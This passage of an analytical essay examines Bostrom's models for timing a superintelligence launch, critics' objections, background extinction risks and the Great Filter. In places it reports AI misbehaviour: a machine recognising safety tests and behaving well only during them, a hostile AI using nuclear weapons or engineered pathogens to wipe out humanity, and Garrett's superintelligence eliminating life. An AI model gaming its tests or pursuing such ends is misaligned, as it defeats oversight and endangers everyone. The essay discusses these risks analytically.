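Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the launch risk over time. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls. People then live longest on average if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

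(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

or immediately if it is already lower. With *m*₀ at 2.5 per cent and *m*₁ at 0.07 per cent, this is a risk of about 3 per cent if research halves the danger every year, 19 per cent if it removes a tenth of it, and 69 per cent if it removes a hundredth. The next table gives some of the resulting waits.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
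|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

This table gives 31 years where Bostrom's gives 14.3. A forum commenter who rebuilt the model found the mistake in Bostrom's table, and the formula gives 31 years.

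He then adds three assumptions one at a time. The first is a 3 per cent discount rate, which favours waiting because it shrinks the value of a very long life. The second is that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which favours speed. The third is that each additional year of life is worth less than the one before, so doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.7 times as good. This third assumption makes people more reluctant to gamble. The results for a launch risk of 50 per cent today are as follows.

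| Assumptions | No safety progress | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Launch now | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With discounting | Never launch | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life also twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years also worth less | Launch now | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom concludes that the added assumptions don't overturn his basic result that the best waits are usually modest. This is true when safety research is fast, but when it is slow, the assumptions can change the answer from launching now to never launching. The models therefore give very little guidance if the safety problem turns out to be hard.

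### Reaching the capability, then pausing

The models so far assume that someone could launch a superintelligence today. Bostrom drops this assumption by adding a first phase, before anyone has a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not separate sharply from superintelligence. In the second phase, the system exists but its developers have not yet deployed it widely. He expects safety research to go much faster at the start of the second phase, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, and then to slow as they run out of easy improvements.

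In his scenarios, researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after the capability arrives, 25 per cent over the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years and 2 per cent a year after that. They remove nearly half the risk in the first 1.3 years. If AGI is five years away and research in the meantime reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year, the best pause is about nine months for an initial risk of 20 per cent, 1.3 years for 50 per cent and five years for 95 per cent.

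Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can shorten the first phase. In the same scenario with an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best plan is to skip all five years, go straight to the capability and pause for 1.3 years. The launch risk is then about 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent after a full first phase. In the model, the extra six percentage points of extinction risk are worth taking because, at the assumed death rate, about 12 per cent of people would die in those five years and the rest would have to wait for a better life.

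This is the source of Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice follows almost directly from his assumption that researchers will learn fastest once they have the real system. He gives plausible reasons for that assumption but no measurements. If a capable machine can hide its faults, researchers may learn less from studying it in the laboratory than he expects. A country or company that has rushed to build such a system may also find it hard to stop there, because its rivals have probably been rushing too.

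Another version includes safety tests. The decision-maker initially thinks the system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the average pause before launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with AGI five years away, they lengthen it from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average launch risk from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In a scenario where the capability already exists, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. He warns that tests are useful only if the people in charge act on the results. The model leaves out the possibility that worries MIRI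 most, which is that a dangerous machine could recognise a test and pass more often by behaving well during it.

### The death rate during the wait

All these calculations probably overstate the harm of waiting for the average person. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of the world's population. The figures differ because most people with 40 years left will die towards the end of that time, and few in the next decade.

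The formula for the best launch date uses only the death rate during the wait. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, replacing an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent with 0.76 per cent raises the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The launch risk by then is 6 per cent instead of 19. The best wait would be slightly shorter than this because the death rate of people now alive rises as they age. So even people who care only about those now alive have more reason to wait than the main tables suggest.

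Averages also hide large conflicts of interest. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes after a successful launch, so waiting a year barely reduces her life expectancy. Under the same formula, someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year should accept a launch risk of up to 48 per cent if research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would tend to favour an early launch.

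One view that supports waiting longer is that a life is more or less complete at about 70, so further years add little. Bostrom replies that people value old age less mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, though it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's life to do so.

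The models also assume that everyone gets the longer life. A forum commenter objected that life-extending treatments might reach only the rich. If the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years and nobody else lived any longer, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and practically no risk of extinction would be worth taking. Bostrom says such distributional questions fall outside his paper.

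### Lives and wishes that the models leave out

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. A forum critic pointed out that the first model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent, about 240 million people, can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. The critic argued that risking everyone's death is even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because killing 97 per cent leaves survivors to carry on.

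Bostrom answered that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years, which the later models partly include. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology continue, even if the expected results are the same, and that many people object to very unequal outcomes. These replies are fair about what he claimed, but in making them he also concedes that life expectancy is a poor guide to whether a gamble is acceptable. His later models still add up expected benefits to people now alive.

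Another objection is that people care about more than their own years of life. Jan Kulveit, who has written about gradual disempowerment, commented that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for relatives. Old people who love their grandchildren may want a later launch than would be best for themselves, while young people who love their parents may want an earlier one, and he expects these effects to roughly cancel out. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis.

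The dispute then turned to how strong that wish is. One critic said that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste and that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens and often leave large debts to later ones. Both are probably right, because people can care less about the future than about themselves and still think extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

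Even a modest concern for the future greatly changes the results. The commenter who found the mistake in the table reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The longer wait would reduce the risk at launch from 19 to 6 per cent and their life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years. If they were willing to give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

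The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. Another commenter feared that powerful people might align superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If so, a launch that killed nobody could still leave most people worse off, and the acceptable risk would be lower than any of the tables show.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for an early launch weakens if ordinary medicine can slow ageing. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years. They might then do best to wait 50 years for a very safe launch, because the wait would cause fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would now.

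Bostrom also tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 0.07 per cent a year as soon as AGI becomes possible. In one scenario, where the initial risk is 50 per cent and the capability already exists, he finds that the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years. It rises to about 15 years when he cuts the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 per cent.

A forum critic complained that the paper models safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), would favour a longer wait. He noted that longevity research has so far moved slowly and hardly anyone has signed up for cryonics, though AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medicine. His caution about the pace is reasonable, but the objection stands because the paper's main tables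 give no weight to such progress. The case for a quick launch depends on superintelligence being by far the best hope of longer life.

### The paper as a case for haste

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work, which he says on the forum might never get done. He also excludes what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. Nobody fully controls the timing, and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. For these reasons, he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

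The mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because he thinks it lets Bostrom argue for racing ahead and then disown the argument. He fears what policymakers will do with the paper. Kulveit likewise predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy and the slogan without the conditions. Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent, since he believes nobody should take such a step without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

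Bostrom told Kulveit that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, but that it may be part of a more complicated view and is worth working out separately. He agreed that people might well misuse the paper. On consent, he said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the odds. That is a good defence of studying the question, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's complaint that a few companies may make the decision for everybody.

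The paper's wording makes the criticism harder to dismiss. Its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view. The copy on Bostrom's website says it "becomes clear" that a reasonably early superintelligence would raise people's life expectancy, while the forum copy says it "becomes plausible". The results justify only the weaker phrase. But Haggstrom makes the paper sound more reckless than it is when he says that it sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95 per cent risk. The basic timing model gives that result only if safety research never makes any progress, and with a 3 per cent discount rate the best choice in the same case is never to launch.

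### What the species stands to lose

Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally maintain "that if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This is true of the people now alive, as it was of every earlier generation, but it does not support the claim that humanity needs advanced AI to survive, which is about the species. One forum critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality.

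The models are no better as evidence for or against the fatality claim, because they take the launch risk as an input. But they show how far what is best for people now alive can differ from what is best for humanity's survival. The next table compares the best wait in the basic timing model with the best wait in Binder's, for a launch risk of 50 per cent today and a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year.

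| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait for people now alive | Humanity's chance of survival | Best wait for the species | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | about 170 years | 77% |
| 10% | about 9 years | 81% | about 38 years | 95% |
| 50% | about 4 years | 96% | about 8 years | 99% |

If safety research halves the risk every year, the launch date that is best for the species comes about four years later than the one that is best for people now alive, and waiting for it raises humanity's chance of survival by three percentage points. If research is slow, everyone now alive would die before the date that is best for the species, and launching within their lifetimes would lower humanity's chance of survival by 27 percentage points.

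## The record of other dangers, and whether AI reduces them

Most of the examples above use a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, which is only an illustration. The real figure matters a great deal, because humanity needs a superintelligence to rescue it only if something else is likely to destroy it. The evidence is much stronger for natural dangers, which people have survived for far longer than they have the dangers of their own inventions.

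### Natural dangers

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to set an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction. This method covers dangers nobody has thought of, which adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and so on might miss. Like Binder, they assume a constant yearly risk. At a rate of 1 in 14,000, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting as long as ours has, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000.

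Humanity's survival record could mislead us because only survivors can look back. Even if most species like ours died out early, the exceptions would still see an unbroken record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this bias by adding a step, such as language or science, that a species must reach before it can study its own past. Suppose the extinction rate is 1 in 1,000 a year and the step normally takes a million years. The few species that reach it before dying out will typically have taken only about a thousand years, so they will look back on a much shorter record than humans do. In the simplest version of the model, the bias changes the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is.

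This reply fails if the step always takes nearly 200,000 years, because every observer would then see a long record no matter how dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that the step always takes that long. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is decent evidence that the timing could vary, though making art and advanced tools falls far short of doing science.

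Other records, which are less biased by the observer's own survival, are consistent with the limits. The highest fossil-based estimate cited for typical mammals is about one extinction per 560,000 years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years, and the vast lava flows linked to several mass extinctions occur about once every 20 to 30 million years.

Even if the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have a 50% chance of lasting another 60,000 years, so natural dangers give no reason to hurry. But this limit covers only dangers that have not grown. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, pass on a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that earlier humans were not. For example, a new disease can now spread by aeroplane. This is a fair point,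 but natural disease would carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous, and most of the risk would then come from those conditions.

### Nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Applying the same method to those 81 years casts doubt only on yearly chances of nuclear war above about 3 per cent, a limit some 2,500 times weaker than the one for natural dangers. If the chance had been 1 per cent every year, humanity would still have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 81 years.

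Near misses suggest that the chance of nuclear war has sometimes been high. President Kennedy put the odds during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Such episodes show how a war could have started, but not how often similar episodes would end in one, because people can study only the cases that ended well.

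Most yearly figures therefore come from surveys. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, or about 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, professional forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, which they thought was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

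Earlier surveys covered smaller events and produced higher estimates. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2 per cent a year. No attack occurred, but this is only weak evidence against the estimate, since events with a 20 per cent chance usually don't happen.

All these figures are about mass death rather than extinction, and 10 million people are about one in 800 of those alive. The main proposed route from nuclear war to extinction is *nuclear winter*, in which soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests.

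How severely a nuclear war would disrupt the climate depends mostly on the amount of soot. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, reports on a University of Exeter simulation in which a limited war puts five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The northern hemisphere cools by about 1 °C on average in the first year, with drops of up to 5 °C in Russia, and the climate stays disturbed for about six years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one group of modellers' estimate that more than five billion people could die in a war between Russia and the United States. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that researchers at American national laboratories such as Los Alamos dispute how severe the effects would be.

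The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed this research. It did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries have today. Some had also assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The report's own largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads. It concluded that the greatest uncertainties are how modern cities would burn and how people would respond to food shortages and social breakdown. Better climate models won't remove the second uncertainty, which matters most for extinction.

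The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon gives the most severe estimate. In the announcement of his CISAC lecture *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), he writes that deaths from environmental change and the collapse of society could approach the population of the planet. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is more hopeful in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues asked whether a hostile AI could exterminate humanity with nuclear weapons. They concluded that even if it fired every warhead at the places with most to burn, it would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and some people would probably live. Toon and Vermeer could both be right. If a war killed 99 per cent of humanity, some 80 million people would remain, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

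Nobody has measured what share of nuclear wars would kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use 0.1 per cent as an illustration. The experts put the chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people at 0.25 per cent a year, so a 0.1 per cent share would make the yearly extinction risk 1 in 400,000. A 1 per cent share would make it 1 in 40,000. With Kennedy's lower odds of war, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been about 1 in 3,000 even at a 0.1 per cent share.

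A war might also make another disaster fatal. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance just when people most needed their governments. A pandemic that a working health service could contain might then be much deadlier.

### Engineered pandemics and mirror life

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics Europeans brought to the Americas killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population, but they know of no credible account of a natural pandemic killing everyone by itself. They worry more about engineered pathogens, such as a "stealth" agent that causes no symptoms at first and infects most of humanity before anyone notices.

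Even an extremely lethal pathogen would not be enough to cause human extinction. Vermeer's team calculated that a pathogen which killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, but the attacker would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

Forecasters disagree widely about this danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* takes its figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The superforecasters' answers imply a 0.08 per cent yearly chance of an engineered pandemic and a 0.2 per cent chance that such a pandemic causes extinction. The experts' answers imply 0.58 and 3.9 per cent. The yearly risk of extinction is therefore about 1 in 625,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 4,400 for the experts. Toby Ord's estimate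 is higher still, at 1 in 30 over a century, or about 1 in 3,000 a year. Within the tournament, the experts' estimate is about seven times the superforecasters' for the chance of a pandemic, about 20 times for the chance that it causes extinction, and so about 140 times overall. Both groups counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left, so humanity might recover from some of these "extinctions".

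*Mirror life* is a newer worry. The building blocks of life come in two mirror-image forms. Known organisms use right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) warns that such a bacterium could spread through the biosphere because immune systems, predators and most medicines are adapted to the natural forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to attempts to make one and published a 299-page technical report, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts. Experts think mirror life could become possible within a few decades.

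Humans might survive mirror organisms. According to *biological risk from the mirror world*, masks and sterilisation would still work, and people might develop mirror antibiotics and vaccines. But they probably couldn't protect whole ecosystems, and in the best case humanity would live on with the small number of species it needs. Speakers at a National Academies workshop stressed how uncertain all this is. Some thought natural barriers might stop anyone from making a self-reproducing mirror organism.

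Mirror life is probably the closest known thing to a black ball in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. But nobody can make it yet, and the scientists who understand it best are asking laboratories not to try. Such restraint doesn't require a superintelligence, but to protect us it would have to last and include everyone able to do the work.

### Climate change

Climate change could kill a great many people, but extinction would require warming far beyond the usual forecasts. Scientists now expect a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C, a narrower range than before, which makes the extremes less likely. In one model, certain clouds break up at about three times today's concentration, adding another 8 °C, but its makers stress that this is very uncertain. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Ord and MacAskill think the direct risk of extinction is very low, while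 Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored".

Vermeer expects that people would survive ordinary warming, by moving towards the poles if necessary. He worries more about industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Someone would have to produce the gases deliberately and hide this from international monitors, so the danger is from a powerful attacker rather than climate change in the usual sense.

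### How large the background hazard is

The next table puts these figures together. Only the limit on natural extinction comes from a physical record. The shares of nuclear wars that kill everyone are assumptions, and the other figures are people's judgements.

| Danger | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Chance that nobody survives it | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural events | not needed for the limit | not needed for the limit | below 0.0001% or 0.001%, depending on the record used |
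| Nuclear war | 0.05% to 0.25% | 0.1% to 1% | 0.00005% to 0.0025% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.08% to 0.58% | 0.2% to 3.9% | 0.00016% to 0.023% |

The sum runs from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 4,000 a year. The top of this range, 0.027 per cent, is about a quarter of the 0.1 per cent used in the earlier examples. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, Binder's model gives a best wait of about 73 years at the top of the range and 160 years at the bottom, compared with 46 years at 0.1 per cent.

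At the top of the range, humanity has about a 77 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years without superintelligence. These dangers therefore make the necessity claim true only over several thousand years or more, and only if nothing else reduces them in that time. Anyone defending the claim over a shorter period has to rely on risks missing from the table. For example, dangers such as a war and a pandemic could combine. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also think that technologies nobody has developed yet may pose the greatest direct risk. They may be right, but no record could confirm it, and forecasters can hardly estimate the risk from an invention they can't describe.

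### A laboratory trial of help to attackers

The claim that humanity needs advanced AI to survive also depends on AI reducing these dangers. Present systems could do the opposite, most plausibly by helping more people make pathogens. AI companies and governments have called this one of the most important emerging risks to study, partly because language models, the systems behind chatbots, now outperform experts on written tests of laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models help beginners do real laboratory work.

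They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

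The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The main measure of success was finishing three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI finished all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent), so AI made no detectable difference.

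This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. There were also signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

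The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner is unlikely to notice such errors. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because careful handling is easier to learn by watching someone. Those who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

The trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and nobody was trying to make something contagious. The success rates therefore overstate how close a beginner is to making a weapon. But the models used are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. They point to newer systems, trained specially for biology, that make far fewer errors with sequences, the area where the novices most needed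 help. Repeating the trial with 2026 models could give quite different results.

### Help to defenders, and the balance

Novices are also less likely than experts to cause extinction, because a weapon that could kill everyone would probably take skilled biologists to build. Hong and colleagues cite other studies in which AI did speed up the work of trained researchers, who can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions. Vaccine developers and states with secret weapons programmes both have such researchers, so if AI mainly helps experts, it may help both groups more than it helps a lone beginner.

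Designing a vaccine faster does not necessarily protect people sooner, since somebody must still test, manufacture and deliver it. AI might do more for detection, for example by finding an unfamiliar sequence in wastewater. If Hong and colleagues' estimate for laboratory tasks applied to whole attacks, AI would make attacks 1.4 times as frequent. Better defences would then have to prevent about 29 per cent of them to keep the danger where it was. At the upper end of the estimate's range, 2.62, they would have to prevent 62 per cent. The trial was not designed to measure whether defenders are gaining that much.

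Defenders have one advantage, since the survival of a few isolated communities would prevent extinction. AI could therefore make pandemics more frequent without making extinction much more likely.

The evidence on nuclear war is thinner. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention the fear that AI could contribute to military escalation. For example, it might help countries find each other's missile submarines, and a country that expects to lose its submarines has a reason to fire first. But when Williams and colleagues asked about submarines becoming easier to detect, the median participant did not change their forecast. AI might improve warnings of a crisis, though forecasts of a war that has never happened are almost impossible to score.

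The same experts thought that six policies together would halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. They most favoured a secure network for leaders to talk in a crisis and national reviews of safeguards against accidental launch, neither of which needs superintelligence. They gave each only a 15 per cent chance of happening, which suggests that the main obstacle is politics. Better advice from an AI would not remove that obstacle unless leaders followed it.

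Vermeer's study of a hostile AI concerns a later stage. He thinks AI could not exterminate humanity unless it had the goal of extinction, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to recruit people and hide its plans, and the means to keep going after society collapsed. These are demanding conditions. *yes rand ai could really cause human extinction crosspost* objects that an advanced AI need not limit itself to the three methods he examined. The objection is sound for a superintelligence, which might find methods nobody has thought of, but it has little bearing on present systems that people use as tools.

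Present AI has probably raised the background hazard a little through biology, but nobody has shown that it has. Making engineered pandemics 1.4 times as frequent, the top of the range, would shorten the best wait in Binder's model only from about 73 years to 67. Making them ten times as frequent would shorten it to about 30 years and cut humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years without superintelligence from 77 per cent to about 10. AI short of superintelligence could make the necessity claim true in this way over a period for which it is now probably false.

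## What the silence of the universe says about AI and survival

Nobody on Earth has built a superintelligence, so human history contains no example of what happens afterwards. Civilisations on older planets may have had to decide long ago whether to build one. If any survived and spread through space, astronomers might expect to see signs of them, but have found none in more than sixty years of looking. Some writers take this silence as a warning about AI, and others find it reassuring.

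Our galaxy contains at least 100 billion stars, and the observable universe contains about 10²². Many of them have planets, and many of those planets are older than Earth. Yet the stars and galaxies all look natural, and nobody from elsewhere appears to have colonised the solar system. This puzzle is called the *Fermi paradox*, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised it with colleagues over lunch in 1950.

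### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) describes nine stages on the path from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads through space: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity as it is now, and finally an expansion that others could see. Since nothing seems to have reached the last stage, at least one of the transitions must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls this obstacle the *Great Filter*.

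If the improbable transition is in the past, humanity has already been lucky and may have a long future. If it is still to come, humanity will probably fail at it, as everyone else has. Evidence that life evolves easily is bad news because it makes a later transition more likely to be the improbable one.

Hanson (2010) shows in *Beware future filters* that humanity would be in trouble even if only a small part of the filter lay ahead. More than 10²⁰ visible stars are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the chance that any one star will produce one must be less than about 1 in 10²⁰. If a tenth of this filter, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead, humanity has at most a 1 per cent chance of expanding. If only a hundredth lies ahead, the chance is about 63 per cent. Nobody can estimate the rest of the filter nearly well enough to tell these two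 cases apart.

In 1998 Hanson thought most of the filter was probably in the past. He counted about nine hard steps in the evolution of life and added two more, getting the right kind of planet and not destroying ourselves soon. If these eleven steps have on average a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting through all of them is 1 in 10²², which is low enough to explain why we see no other civilizations.

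The fossil record can help identify the hard steps, but it can't show how hard they were. Hanson gives the example of someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the attempt will almost certainly fail. In the rare cases where it succeeds, the last two locks each take about a quarter of an hour on average, although one is ten times as hard as the other. A long gap in evolution therefore suggests a hard step, but the gap would be much the same whether the odds of that step were one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

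In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) considers the step from simple to complex cells a good candidate for the improbable step. It took about 1.8 billion years and, as far as anyone knows, happened only once. He hopes that spacecraft will find Mars sterile. If life had started independently on two planets of the same star, its origin could hardly be the improbable step, and a Martian animal fossil would rule out several other steps too. Our existence is not evidence that life is common, since every observer lives on a planet where intelligent life arose.

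A filter that lies ahead has to stop virtually every civilisation. Asteroids and volcanoes can't do this, because some civilisations would escape them. Nor could a collapse that set a civilisation back by several thousand years, because the survivors would have plenty of time to rebuild. Bostrom therefore suspects a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that destroys almost all of those that do. His candidates include superintelligence with destructive goals.

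A filter ahead of us only has to prevent visible expansion, which need not kill anyone. Humanity might survive for a billion years on Earth under a government, or a machine, that never lets anyone leave. Hanson allows for this, though the ban would have to work forever.

### Garrett's case for AI as the filter

AI came up in this discussion as early as September 1996, when a correspondent on a mailing list suggested that the filter might lie ahead and that AIs would have to be benevolent and able to contain ruthless systems, or everything would collapse. In *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) replied that a filter ahead would leave humanity a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of expanding, and that people should then become obsessed with finding and avoiding disasters.

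In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett argues that AI improves much faster than space travel, because software faces few physical limits while rockets need energy and materials and have to work in a harsh environment. Superintelligence might be a few decades away, but a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take centuries. He expects other civilisations to face the same imbalance, so each would develop superintelligence while still living on a single planet.

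Garrett thinks disaster could come before or after superintelligence. Rival groups may build AI into their weapons, and decisions made at machine speed could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that destroys the people and the machines. If a civilisation survives this danger, its superintelligence may regard living creatures as a waste of energy and space and could eliminate them with an engineered virus.

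He then uses the *Drake equation*, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time. The number is the rate at which such civilisations arise, multiplied by *L*, the number of years for which they last. The astronomical terms (how fast stars form, how many have planets and how many of those planets suit life) come to about 0.1 a year. On an optimistic view, the chance that life starts on such a planet and goes on to produce a technical civilisation is also about 0.1. This gives

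*N* = 0.01 × *L*.

If AI ruins civilisations within 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist in the galaxy at a time. Garrett concludes that such short lifespans are consistent with the failure of radio searches to detect other civilisations.

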